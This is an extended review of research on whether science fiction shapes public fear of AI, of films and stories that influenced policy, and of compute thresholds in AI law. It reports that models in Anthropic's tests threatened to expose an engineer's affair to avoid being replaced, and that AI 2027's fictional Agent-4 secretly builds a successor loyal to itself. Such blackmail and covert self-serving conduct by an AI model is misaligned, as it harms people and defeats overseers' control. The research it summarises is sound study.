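In a study published in 2018, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction drives opposition to autonomous weapons, using a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. Some people read about "killer robots" and others about autonomous weapons. The researchers also asked everyone which science fiction films and series they had seen, half of them before the questions about weapons and half afterwards. If films drive the fear, a reminder of them should increase opposition. Young and Carpenter write in Good Authority that neither the phrase "killer robots" nor the reminder had a significant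 effect on the public as a whole.

The keenest viewers, however, were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other people were, and their opposition was stronger if the list of films came first. The second result is more persuasive because the researchers randomly assigned who saw the list first, whereas people chose how many films to watch. It suggests that thinking about science fiction does affect opinions about weapons for a small group.

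This is consistent with the Delaware survey, in which keen viewers liked AI more than others did, because a person can look forward to having a robot clean her house and still not want robots to carry guns.

In an earlier survey, Carpenter found that support for a ban did not change when she called the movement the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" instead of a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons. She concluded that the weapons themselves, rather than the label, frighten people, although the label helps the campaign get into the news. When she and Young let people explain their opposition in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or practical reasons for not letting a machine decide whom to kill.

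The political scientist Michael Horowitz found that support for autonomous weapons rises when people hear that the weapons are more necessary, as he explains in Duck of Minerva (2016). Respondents seem to have cared more about the weapons' purpose than their name.

### What one picture or one film does

The March 2020 survey also contained an experiment, reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021). All 1,936 respondents received a definition of AI. Some then read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, some read that it could "spell the end of humanity", some read both statements, and some read neither. Each person also saw either no picture, or pictures of Siri and Alexa, of two friendly household robots, or of the Terminator and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film. The researchers assigned the statements and the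 pictures separately and at random.

The pictures alone made no clear difference, and the text made a small one. On the same scale from 0 to 4, people who read the hopeful statement averaged 2.59 and people who read the frightening one averaged 2.41, but neither group differed significantly from people who read no statement, who averaged 2.50. Pictures mattered somewhat when they matched the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who read the hopeful statement and saw Siri and Alexa, and lowest, at 2.22, among people who read the frightening statement and saw the Terminator and Ultron. The lowest average was still slightly on the favourable side of the scale's midpoint.

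A menacing picture may therefore strengthen an argument even though it contains no argument itself. A picture of a metal skull beside a newspaper's warning about AI might alarm readers more than the warning alone, while the same picture above a report on medical scans might have no effect. But people saw each picture only once, in an online questionnaire, and the researchers measured the effect immediately.

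In a University of Delaware thesis, Obozintsev also found that different descriptions of AI had little effect on opinions. In their own words, however, her participants repeatedly cited threatening computers and killer robots as the basis for their understanding of AI. Films may give people their picture of AI without determining whether they support it.

Whole films are a stronger treatment than pictures. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed 29 people, mostly students, at a German university *Robot and Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends the robot that looks after him. Another 27 people watched a science fiction film without robots. The researchers then asked both groups whether they would use a care robot for themselves or their relatives.

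People who watched *Robot and Frank* had a much clearer idea of what a care robot could do, by one point on a five-point scale, but they were not significantly more willing to use one. The difference in willingness was 0.16 points immediately afterwards and 0.12 points two weeks later. With so few participants, the true effect could have been anywhere from a moderate fall to a fairly large rise.

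Appel and colleagues nevertheless write that science fiction leads to greater acceptance, based on an indirect effect. The film gave people a clearer idea of the robot, people with a clearer idea felt that robots fitted better into their lives, and people who felt this way were more willing to use one. Only the first step was tested by assigning films at random. The other two are correlations, which could also arise if people who already liked robots were more interested in learning what they do.

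In an earlier experiment, Mara and Appel (2015) gave some people a short story about a robot and others a leaflet about the same robot. Those who read the story found the robot less eerie, apparently because it seemed more human. Both experiments used friendly or harmless robots, though, so they provide little evidence of how *The Terminator* affects viewers.

In experiments, fiction can change some attitudes. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence. The same stories did not reduce their trust in politics, although many people assume that dystopias make us cynical.

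### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because people choose what they watch, which can hide an effect of films on fear. Technology lovers may watch more science fiction, and nervous people may avoid frightening films. Viewers could then be calmer than non-viewers even if the films made each of them slightly more afraid. Brewer and colleagues controlled for many differences between viewers and non-viewers, but not for how easily a person is frightened.

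Experiments solve this problem but last minutes or hours. Cultivation theory concerns years of exposure to the same messages, so it predicts little effect from one picture of Ultron, especially on a 50-year-old who has known about killer robots since childhood. There is good evidence that years of fiction can have an effect. The economists Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea found that women in Brazil had fewer children in areas that the television network Globo's signal had reached. Globo's soap operas, which people watched almost every night, mostly showed small families. An experiment that showed one episode to 50 students would probably have found no effect.

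*Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* (2026) applies cultivation theory to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. It examines how exposure to news and entertainment is associated with people's expectations. Such a study can cover long-term exposure, but people choose what they watch, so their expectations may affect their viewing as well as result from it.

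A harder problem is that almost nobody has avoided science fiction completely. People who have never seen *The Terminator* know its robot from jokes, adverts and the pictures above news articles. Surveys therefore compare heavy exposure with light exposure, not with none. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described the same difficulty with smoking. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, he wrote, studies comparing individuals would suggest that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because smoking could not explain why one person fell ill and another did not. If everyone has absorbed the same stories about AI, comparing viewers could miss even a large effect.

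The studies also measure different things. Liang and Lee asked about fear, Brewer and colleagues about support for developing AI, and Mara and Appel about how eerie a robot seemed. Someone could find a humanlike robot creepy and have no objection to a chatbot. Most of this research took place before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and few people at that time had used a system that could hold a conversation. People who now use AI every day may rely less on films to imagine it.

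Some of the apparent conflict comes from sample size. With about 500 people in each group, Bingaman and colleagues would probably have detected a difference of 0.16 points between those who saw the Terminator and those who saw no picture, but they could easily have missed anything much smaller. A correlation like Liang and Lee's corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.11 points on that scale, and Bingaman and colleagues would have needed more than 1,000 people in each group to find it reliably. So researchers can report no effect in one study and a significant effect in the other even if the true effect is the same in both.

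### What the keenest viewers add to public fear

Young and Carpenter's results can seem contradictory, because science fiction had a strong effect on fans but none that they could detect in the public. An illustrative sum shows how both can be true. Suppose that 15% of adults are heavy viewers, and that science fiction raises the share of them who fear AI by 10 percentage points, say from 50% to 60%. Suppose it has no effect on anyone else. Then fear in the whole population rises by

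0.15 × 10 = 1.5 points.

A poll of 1,000 people could not detect this rise, because its margin of error is about three points. The rise is also small compared with the changes that pollsters have recorded. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI grew by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023. To produce that growth, science fiction would have had to change the minds of about 93% of heavy viewers within eight months.

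A weak effect on everyone could matter more than a strong effect on fans. If films made every group three points more fearful, public fear would rise twice as much as in the first example. None of the studies can rule out an effect of that size.

The sum also leaves out viewers' influence on other people. A heavy viewer who becomes a journalist, a senator or an AI researcher can influence many people who never watch science fiction. Surveys of viewers would not measure this indirect effect of films.

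### Whether Japan is less afraid because of its fiction

People who blame films for the fear of AI often point to Japan. Its fiction has Astro Boy and Doraemon where Hollywood has the Terminator, and its people are said to welcome robots. This argument holds only if the Japanese are less afraid and their fiction is the reason.

The evidence on the first point is mixed. In 2007 the robotics researcher Christoph Bartneck and his colleagues published a survey of negative attitudes to robots among 467 people in seven countries. The Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests, and the Americans were the most positive. About half of the participants came from online groups for owners and fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so they were not typical of their countries. Karl MacDorman, Sandosh Vasudevan and Chin-Chang Ho compared staff at a Japanese and an American university in 2009. The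 Japanese staff had much more experience with robots, but in a test of unconscious associations both groups connected weapons more readily with robots than with people.

General surveys about AI fit the stereotype better. In a 2023 Ipsos survey of 31 countries, Japan had the smallest share of respondents who said products using AI made them nervous, about a quarter. But people can be calm about AI because they like it or because they rarely think about it, and Japanese respondents were also among the least likely to say they understood what AI was.

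The survey by Kelley and colleagues helps test the second point, although it did not include Japan. In July 2019 they asked 10,005 people in eight countries what feelings the phrase "artificial intelligence" brought to mind, and sorted each answer into one or more groups.

| Country | Worrying | Exciting | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 33% | 14% | 9% |
| Australia | 31% | 17% | 9% |
| France | 31% | 10% | 11% |
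| United States | 30% | 15% | 7% |
| Brazil | 21% | 23% | 14% |
| South Korea | 14% | 6% | 19% |
| Nigeria | 11% | 25% | 11% |
| India | 9% | 36% | 18% |

Indians were the least worried, although one of India's biggest hits, the Tamil film *Enthiran* (2010), is about a robot that turns on its maker. South Koreans were about half as likely as Americans to express worry. Kelley and colleagues connect the South Korean answers with everyday experience, since the country had more robots for its size than any other and respondents often mentioned home automation. Although South Koreans found AI useful, they were also the most likely to expect it to weaken personal relationships (61%).

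These figures need some caution because the samples in India, Nigeria and Brazil were more urban than the population, and people on Indian panels are especially likely to give answers they think will please. But the pattern looks more like a difference in how people expect AI to affect their lives than in what they watch. People in fast-growing economies may expect more from new technology.

Japanese fiction is also more like Hollywood's than the argument requires. *Terminator 2* was a hit in Japan, and in the Japanese manga and film *Ghost in the Shell*, a program created by the government escapes its makers and declares itself a living being. Americans, meanwhile, grew up with the friendly robots R2-D2 and C-3PO in *Star Wars*.

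Any calm in Japan has several other possible explanations. The country's workforce is shrinking, so a robot is more likely to fill an empty post than to take someone's job. Large firms traditionally kept their workers when they automated, and the government has promoted robots for decades. Some writers also cite Shinto, in which objects can have spirits. Comparing Japan with the United States cannot separate these causes, because the two countries differ in all of them. Friendly robots may even be popular in Japanese fiction because the Japanese already liked robots.

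### Other reasons to fear AI

Apart from films, the most obvious reason to fear AI is the risk of losing a job to it. In the eight-country survey, 53% expected AI to destroy jobs and 22% expected it to create them, while 52% expected to have less privacy because of AI and 23% expected to have more. Respondents gave these answers three years before ChatGPT was released, and some mentioned things they had noticed themselves, such as adverts for products they had only talked about. What employers and advertisers do explains these worries better than science fiction does.

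The survey also asked where people learned about AI. Films and television shows came third, at 40%, behind social media (45%) and television news and commentary (42%). Only 13% said they learned by using products that contain AI. Entertainment is therefore a common source, but most people also learn about AI elsewhere.

News may increase fear in some periods and reduce it in others. Brewer and colleagues examined 114 American news stories from 2020 and found that 55% presented AI as progress and 33% as a possible disaster. That may be why people who followed technology news became more favourable towards AI. But they were also more likely than others to mention dangers when they thought about AI, so they may have learned about both the progress and the dangers from the same coverage.

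Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) provide more recent evidence in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*. In spring 2024 they gave 1,491 Americans short extracts from real articles about language, medicine and dating. Half read about advances in AI, such as GPT-4 or the companion chatbot Replika, and half read about other scientific advances in the same fields. People trusted the AI advances less, and the gap was smallest for medicine and largest for dating. Of the factors they measured, fear explained the most of the gap for language, while doubts about the benefit to society explained the most for dating.

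These participants were wary after reading accurate reports with no robots or villains in them. The reports may not have caused the wariness, because there was no comparison group that read nothing and the participants may have distrusted AI already. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's survey experiments are better evidence that news can cause fear, because headlines about catastrophic risk made their participants more worried about a catastrophe.

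Expert warnings also fit the timing of the increase in concern. The open letter calling for a pause appeared in March 2023, and two months later the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Films fit the timing less well. Two films about dangerous AI came out in 2023, *M3GAN* in January and a *Mission: Impossible* film that summer, but Hollywood had been releasing such films for decades without a similar increase in concern.

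However, ChatGPT and the warnings arrived together, so polls cannot separate their effects. Science fiction may also have prepared people for both. Someone who thought *The Terminator* was absurd in 1984 might have taken it more seriously after a long conversation with a chatbot. The film might then explain why people feared a takeover as well as unemployment, but not why fear rose in 2023.

Distrust of companies is another possible cause of the fear of AI. In the 2020 Delaware survey, 61% of Americans trusted technology companies to develop and use AI. By September 2026, 74% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The questions differ too much to measure the decline precisely. Fear could also cause the distrust, since people who think AI may kill them are unlikely to trust those building it.

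In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal found that even hopeful stories can worry people. They asked a representative sample of British adults about four hopes for AI and four matching fears. Only the hopes of an easier life and a longer one produced more excitement than concern. The hopes of AI companions and military strength did not. Respondents also felt that they could not influence how AI developed, and many blamed the power of companies or governments. Stories about benevolent machines might therefore reassure fewer people than their writers expect, because someone else could still control the machines.

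### A study that could settle the question

Ideally, researchers would randomly decide which children grow up with stories about hostile machines, then measure their views of AI as adults, but nobody can run that study. More practically, researchers could pay several thousand adults to watch one film or series a week for six months, randomly assigning each person to hostile AI, friendly AI or science fiction without AI. They would ask about takeover, jobs and privacy separately, and repeat the questions a year later to see whether any effect lasted.

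Such a trial would need about 1,600 people in each group, or 4,800 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in fear from 50% to 55%. It should also include questions about particular policies, such as whether an AI agent may spend money without approval. If the hostile films raised fear without changing the answers to these questions, legislators would have little reason to worry about the films' influence.

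A null result would rule out a large effect of six months' viewing in adults, but not an effect of films people saw at the age of ten. To test for that, researchers would need a case where some places happened to receive a popular series about AI years before similar places nearby, much as Globo reached different parts of Brazil at different times.

A follow-up to the 2020 Delaware survey would be cheaper. More than two years before ChatGPT's release, the survey asked 1,936 Americans how often they watched science fiction, so the events of 2023 could not have influenced their answers. If NORC, the research organisation that ran the survey, can still reach enough of them, Brewer and colleagues could ask the same questions again. If the heavy viewers have become much more afraid than people who watched less but started with the same opinions and similar backgrounds, that would suggest science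 fiction had prepared them to fear AI. If both groups changed by the same amount, the increase more likely came from what everyone experienced after 2022.

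## How fiction shapes imagination, language and policy

Fiction could influence the debate about AI without making anyone more afraid. A person who expects nothing like *The Terminator* to happen may still mention it when asked what could go wrong. Surveys that measure fear would miss this, as well as the effect of a film on one president or of a novel on the engineer who sets out to build what it describes.

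### What students in Budapest could imagine

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, distinguish what people can imagine from what they expect. They interviewed 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest, half before ChatGPT was released (October 2021 to April 2022) and half after (October 2024 to February 2025). None was studying for a STEM degree, and only 15 said they liked science fiction.

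The researchers asked each student to describe a very bad long-term future involving AI and robots, and a very good one, however unlikely. In a separate part of the interview they asked what the student thought would really happen.

Students easily imagined bad futures, describing uprisings, machine dictatorships and people with nothing left to do. One pictured everything in flames and a civil war between humans and robots, and said this probably came from a film whose title he didn't know. Asked for a negative future, one student just said, "Like the Matrix!" About a third used a well-known work as shorthand in this way and expected the interviewer to fill in the rest.

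Descriptions of good futures were mostly short and vague. One student said that health care and education would be much better and every country would be safer. Many described comfort at home, such as robots that cook and wash the dishes, which are not far from products already on sale. Few could think of a hopeful film, though some borrowed the pleasant opening scenes of a story that later goes wrong. More than half said the negative future was easier to describe. Some who found the positive future easier may have been expressing a hope, like the student who said this was partly because he wanted it to happen.

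Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap". They think people want a better future but lack the stories to describe one, because science fiction has many plots about disaster and few about success.

The students expected a much milder future. Most thought the catastrophes unlikely, or put them 100 to 200 years away, and considered a moderately pleasant future more achievable. They usually thought science fiction exaggerates a real problem, though six called it entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic. A few students found the films so gloomy that they reacted against them and became more positive about AI.

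Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without prompting. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight brought it up anyway. Another student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Far fewer people in the 2020 Delaware survey mentioned science fiction when asked what AI brought to mind. The difference may come from the task, since survey respondents could answer in one word, while the students had up to an hour and had to invent a future.

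Students in the second wave relied less on films. Many had used ChatGPT or an image generator, and they talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair automated decisions. Some worried that AI was already making real art, which students in the first wave had often assumed would not happen for a long time, if ever.

The sample of 60 people was small and not random, so the counts can't be generalized to all Hungarians. Vicsek and Pinter add that young, educated people may fear AI less than others, and have probably seen more dystopias than their grandparents. They found no specifically Hungarian references, which suggests Hollywood's influence was strong.

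The interviews also lack a comparison with another subject. Bad futures may be easier to describe on any topic, because a war is a series of events and good health care is mostly an absence of trouble. If the same students had described farming or medicine in 2100 and their utopias had been equally short on detail, fiction about AI would explain little of the gap.

### What the gap might mean for politics

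Vicsek and Pinter argue that people who can't describe a good future can only react to harms and leave others to decide what the technology is for. They also worry that vivid depictions of distant disasters draw attention away from biased software and lost jobs. They propose backcasting, in which a group agrees on a desirable future and works backwards to the steps that would lead there. They mention a Future of Life Institute contest for stories set in a plausible, positive 2045. But they warn that hopeful visions can become publicity for technology firms or reflect only what rich countries want.

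They did not measure any political behaviour, so these consequences are an argument rather than a finding. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments count somewhat against the worry about attention, because headlines about catastrophe did not reduce people's concern about immediate harms. A voter may not need an elaborate utopia, since even the simple hope of curing diseases is enough for someone to weigh a delay against the patients who would have to wait.

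The gap in what people can imagine matters more for the details of a limit on AI than for whether they want one. Someone who can picture only a machine uprising may know that she wants a ban but have no view on what conditions should end it.

### Films as shorthand

Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver in the Associated Press's report on its autumn 2026 poll, used *The Terminator* much as the students did, as a reference that others would recognise. In the Los Angeles Times, he describes it as a film where "the robots came back and killed everybody" and says that people relate to it, then adds that he doesn't know where AI will end up.

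Comparing a real event to a familiar story explains it quickly, but can also suggest parallels that don't exist. In NPR's *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming*, the science correspondent Geoff Brumfiel compares the attack on Hugging Face with *Ex Machina*, because in both cases people had no idea how the machine would behave. The comparison is accurate on that point, but a listener who extends it to the machines' motives will be misled. Ava, the film's AI, plans her escape from the start, whereas METR concluded that OpenAI's agents were mainly trying to find out how a test would score them.

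The same titles can also make a warning sound silly. Vicsek and Pinter point out that people may dismiss a real concern because it resembles a film. Zvi objects to this in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, since any accurate description of very powerful AI would sound like science fiction.

### Reagan and *WarGames*

The best-documented case of a film affecting computer policy began in June 1983 with *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer, thinks he has found a game and nearly starts a world war. Ronald Reagan saw it and could not stop thinking about it. According to MEL Magazine, cabinet members and congressmen tried not to smirk as he retold the plot at a White House meeting on 8 June.

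Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether such a thing could happen. In his book *Dark Territory*, the journalist Fred Kaplan writes that Vessey returned a week later and told Reagan that "the problem is much worse than you think". After fifteen months of memos, studies and working groups, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers, on 17 September 1984.

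The film clearly prompted Reagan's question, and Kaplan traces the directive to that question. But specialists already knew of the danger. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 that outsiders could get into networked computers, and the film's writers consulted him. Strategic Study India (2016), which reposts an article by Kaplan, identifies the directive's main author as Donald Latham, a former analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA). Vessey had assigned him to answer Reagan. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 145* (1984) opens with advances in microelectronics and the merging of computers with telecommunications, not with hackers or films.

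*WarGames* therefore seems to have influenced the timing of the government's action more than its content. Latham's directive put the NSA in charge of securing computers across the government and beyond, an idea that does not appear in the film. Congress objected to giving an intelligence agency this power. EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987* explains that a law passed three years after the directive returned responsibility for unclassified civilian systems to a civilian agency and limited the NSA to technical help.

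Officials who base a policy on a story still choose which part of it to use. *WarGames* also has a plot about autonomy, in which the military has replaced the crews who launch nuclear missiles with a computer that cannot distinguish a game from a war. Reagan asked about the break-in, and the answer he received was also about the break-in.

### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. At Camp David that summer or autumn, he and his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Reed told the Associated Press that the film would have given Biden plenty to worry about "if he hadn't already been concerned". Fortune (2023) makes the stronger claim that the AI villain "helped inspire" the order.

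Reed's remark describes the film as adding to a worry Biden already had, and the dates support this. *Biden shocks Big Tech with an executive order that looks strong* (Jones, 2023) includes a photograph of Biden discussing AI with his science advisers in April, three months before the film came out. According to News 12, his science council focused on AI at two meetings and his Cabinet discussed it at two more. Biden had also seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and learned that software could imitate a voice from a three-second recording.

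On 21 July, nine days after the film opened in American cinemas, the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies and said it was already developing an executive order. The film could have prompted that work only if Biden saw it very early. It may have made him more eager to finish the order, but nobody has identified a provision that he added because of it. The anecdote about the weekend at Camp David describes Biden's mood, whereas Reagan's question led to an inquiry that historians can trace.

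### Stories written to persuade

Some campaigners produce their own fiction. In November 2017, the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, an eight-minute film made with Stuart Russell. In it, swarms of palm-sized drones use facial recognition to find and kill politicians and students. The drones obey whoever sends them, so the film is about human misuse rather than machine rebellion.

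Campaigners showed *Slaughterbots* in Geneva as a new group of government experts on autonomous weapons held its first meeting. They had launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots four years earlier. Diplomats had already been discussing the subject since 2014 and had agreed in 2016 to set up the group. The film reached a large audience online and provoked a public argument. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, called its scenario implausible, partly because defenders would develop countermeasures, and Russell and his colleagues published a reply. No government seems to have credited the film with changing its position, and the talks still had not produced binding rules in November 2026.

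*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, combines a story with a forecast. It follows a fictional American company whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. One of them, Agent-4, secretly designs its successor to serve Agent-4's goals. In one ending, the United States races against China and the AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control, though only a few of them hold power. The writers tested parts of the plot in role-playing exercises and published supporting research on topics such as computing power and the speed of progress.

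At least one senior official read *AI 2027*. Vice President J. D. Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it and that the subject worried him. When Douthat asked about a pause, Vance replied that China might not pause too. Vance had argued for faster development in Paris that February, before the scenario was published, and the administration continued in that direction afterwards. The record shows no resulting change in policy. Such a change would have been hard to attribute to *AI 2027* anyway, because other people were making the same arguments at the time.

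A detailed scenario can mislead as evidence because each uncertain step makes it less likely, while readers tend to find it more likely. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones do, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension was. The second group gave a higher figure, although a suspension that follows an invasion can't be more likely than a suspension for any reason. A scenario can still be useful if readers examine the separate steps, since it makes vague assumptions specific enough to dispute.

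Experiments can also serve as stories. *Agentic Misalignment*, published by Anthropic, reports tests in which AI models at a fictional company learned that an engineer planned to replace them and was having an affair. Some threatened to expose him. The people were also invented, and Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real use when it published the results. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the company's alignment team, who said the purpose was to have something to describe to policymakers that was "visceral enough to land with people". The researchers therefore chose the scenario partly for its effect on an audience, though this does not make the result false. Demand Progress soon included the blackmail of users as an example in its poll.

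### What builders take from fiction

The physicist Leo Szilard gave an unusually clear account of how a novel influenced him. In 1932 he read H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel that described atomic bombs. The next year he worked out how a nuclear chain reaction might release energy. Szilard later said that he knew what this would mean because he had read Wells, and so he tried to keep his patent secret. His idea relied on James Chadwick's 1932 discovery of the neutron, not on any physics in the novel.

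Leaders of AI companies also often refer to novels and films. Demis Hassabis has praised Iain M. Banks's Culture books as a picture of a good future with AI. Elon Musk called his company's chatbot Grok, a word from Robert Heinlein's *Stranger in a Strange Land*, and named SpaceX's landing platforms after Banks's spaceships. Dario Amodei took the title of his hopeful 2024 essay, "Machines of Loving Grace", from a poem by Richard Brautigan. *Dario Amodei’s 《The Adolescence of Technology》*, by madplay, traces the central image of Amodei's more worried 2026 essay to Carl Sagan's novel *Contact* and its question of how a civilisation survives its technological adolescence.

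Names and titles show what these people have read, but little about what they would otherwise have built. The link to fiction is closer when a product resembles the story. In May 2024, as OpenAI presented a talking version of ChatGPT, Sam Altman posted the single word "her". Scarlett Johansson, who voices the AI Samantha in the film *Her*, said she had refused to lend the company her voice and that one of ChatGPT's voices sounded eerily like hers. OpenAI denied imitating her but withdrew the voice. Any borrowing from the film was presumably selective, since it ends with the AI systems leaving their users.

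AI builders and their critics often read the same fiction and take different ideas from it. A novel can suggest that a machine is worth building, but investors, available hardware and competitors more obviously influence when a company builds it and how much freedom the company gives it.

### Fiction in the training text

Language models learn from text that includes stories about hostile AI, and some researchers suspect that they then imitate the characters. Euronews (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed its models' blackmail on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, call science fiction the most likely source of the models' expectations about AI. They cut blackmail from 65% to 19% of test runs by adding documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs. This shows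 that good examples help, but not that bad ones caused the problem, and the team also blames gaps in its own safety training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the cause more directly by training small models from scratch on different text and giving them two-choice dilemmas. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful option 45% of the time. The figure was 51% with extra documents about badly behaved AIs, 31% with most discussion of AI removed, and 9% with extra documents about well-behaved AIs. The rise to 51% occurred only on questions that the added documents were based on, and after further training as an assistant, the model given those documents behaved better than the one trained on ordinary web text. The documents included news and research papers as well as fiction, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of stories, and choosing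 an answer is much simpler than acting as an agent. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes further training of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about humans, including 100 in which a helpful character gives harmful advice after an insult. The model then gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones, so removing hostile AIs from the training text would still leave harmful examples set by human characters.

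## Whether a threshold can be measured and enforced

A workable limit needs a quantity that rises with the danger, that developers can measure before they cross the threshold, and that outsiders can check. California has written part of this into its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces. From January 2027, a state department must review the law's definitions every year and consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how complicated the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Training compute, tested capability and autonomy each meet some of these requirements.

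### Training compute

Training compute is the easiest of the three to measure in advance. A developer has to reserve chips and electricity well before a large training run, and can estimate the total compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, developers are expected under the European Union's AI Act to know before they finish a model that it will exceed the threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives this ease of use as the main reason lawmakers rely on compute, but acknowledges that compute identifies dangerous systems imperfectly.

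The European Commission's *Article 51* sets the EU threshold at 10²⁵ operations, above which regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities". A developer may contest this presumption, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), and the Commission can also designate an equally capable model that used less compute. Three American states use 10²⁶, about five times the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, and count later fine-tuning as well as the original training run.

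| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Assess and reduce serious risks |
| California, from January 2026 | 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework and a report on each model; report serious incidents |
| New York, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Similar, with faster incident reports and a disclosure statement |
| Illinois, mostly from 2028 | 10²⁶ | Similar, with a yearly independent audit |

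In the three states, the heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. None of the four laws forbids a model solely for the amount of compute used to train it. New York's original law barred large developers from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", but Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the state removed this ban in March 2026, before the law took effect. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains the first audit requirement of its kind. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ today, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

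The main problem with a compute threshold is that developers need less compute each year to reach the same ability, because they find better training methods and data. If an ability needs *C* operations today and the requirement falls by a factor *r* each year, after *t* years it needs *C* / *r*ᵗ.

Estimates of *r* vary widely. The best-known comes from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that they found the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of about 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a newer estimate of about 6. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examines models from 2023 to 2025, includes the training that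 follows the initial run, and estimates 16 to 60.

Suppose a model needs 10²⁶ operations today. The compute needed for an equally capable model would fall as follows:

| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years | Time until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6x | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 16x | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²³ | 10 months |
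| 60x | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

After about two years at 3x, or seven months at 60x, a developer could match the model without reaching the EU's threshold. MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. Such a cluster could perform about 5 × 10²³ operations in a year at full speed. After just under five years at 3x, or less than 16 months at 60x, that would be enough to train an equivalent of the model.

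Relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind these estimates could change some of them by nearly a factor of ten, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run: the move to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between a model's size and its training data. If that is right, someone secretly training a model on a few chips would gain less from new methods than the averages suggest.

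Compute also remains a good guide to which new models are the most capable. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that progress at the frontier comes mainly from using more compute. Better methods matter most for models below the frontier that are trained with less compute, which these thresholds don't cover.

Lawmakers therefore have to decide whether to raise or lower a threshold over time. California's yearly review is meant to keep its definition on models at the frontier. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so a threshold that followed the frontier would rise at that rate. A threshold that followed a fixed level of danger would have to fall by a factor of three a year, on the slower estimate. If both started at the same level, the first would be 225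 times the second after two years. California's legislators acknowledged in the act that models behind the frontier may one day pose a catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

Developers can also give a model an ability without doing all the computing themselves, for example by distilling it from a larger model. EU guidelines count the larger model's compute too, but New York dropped its clause on distilled models when it amended its law. Developers can instead train a smaller model and let it compute for longer on each question, which adds nothing to its training compute.

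### Tested capability

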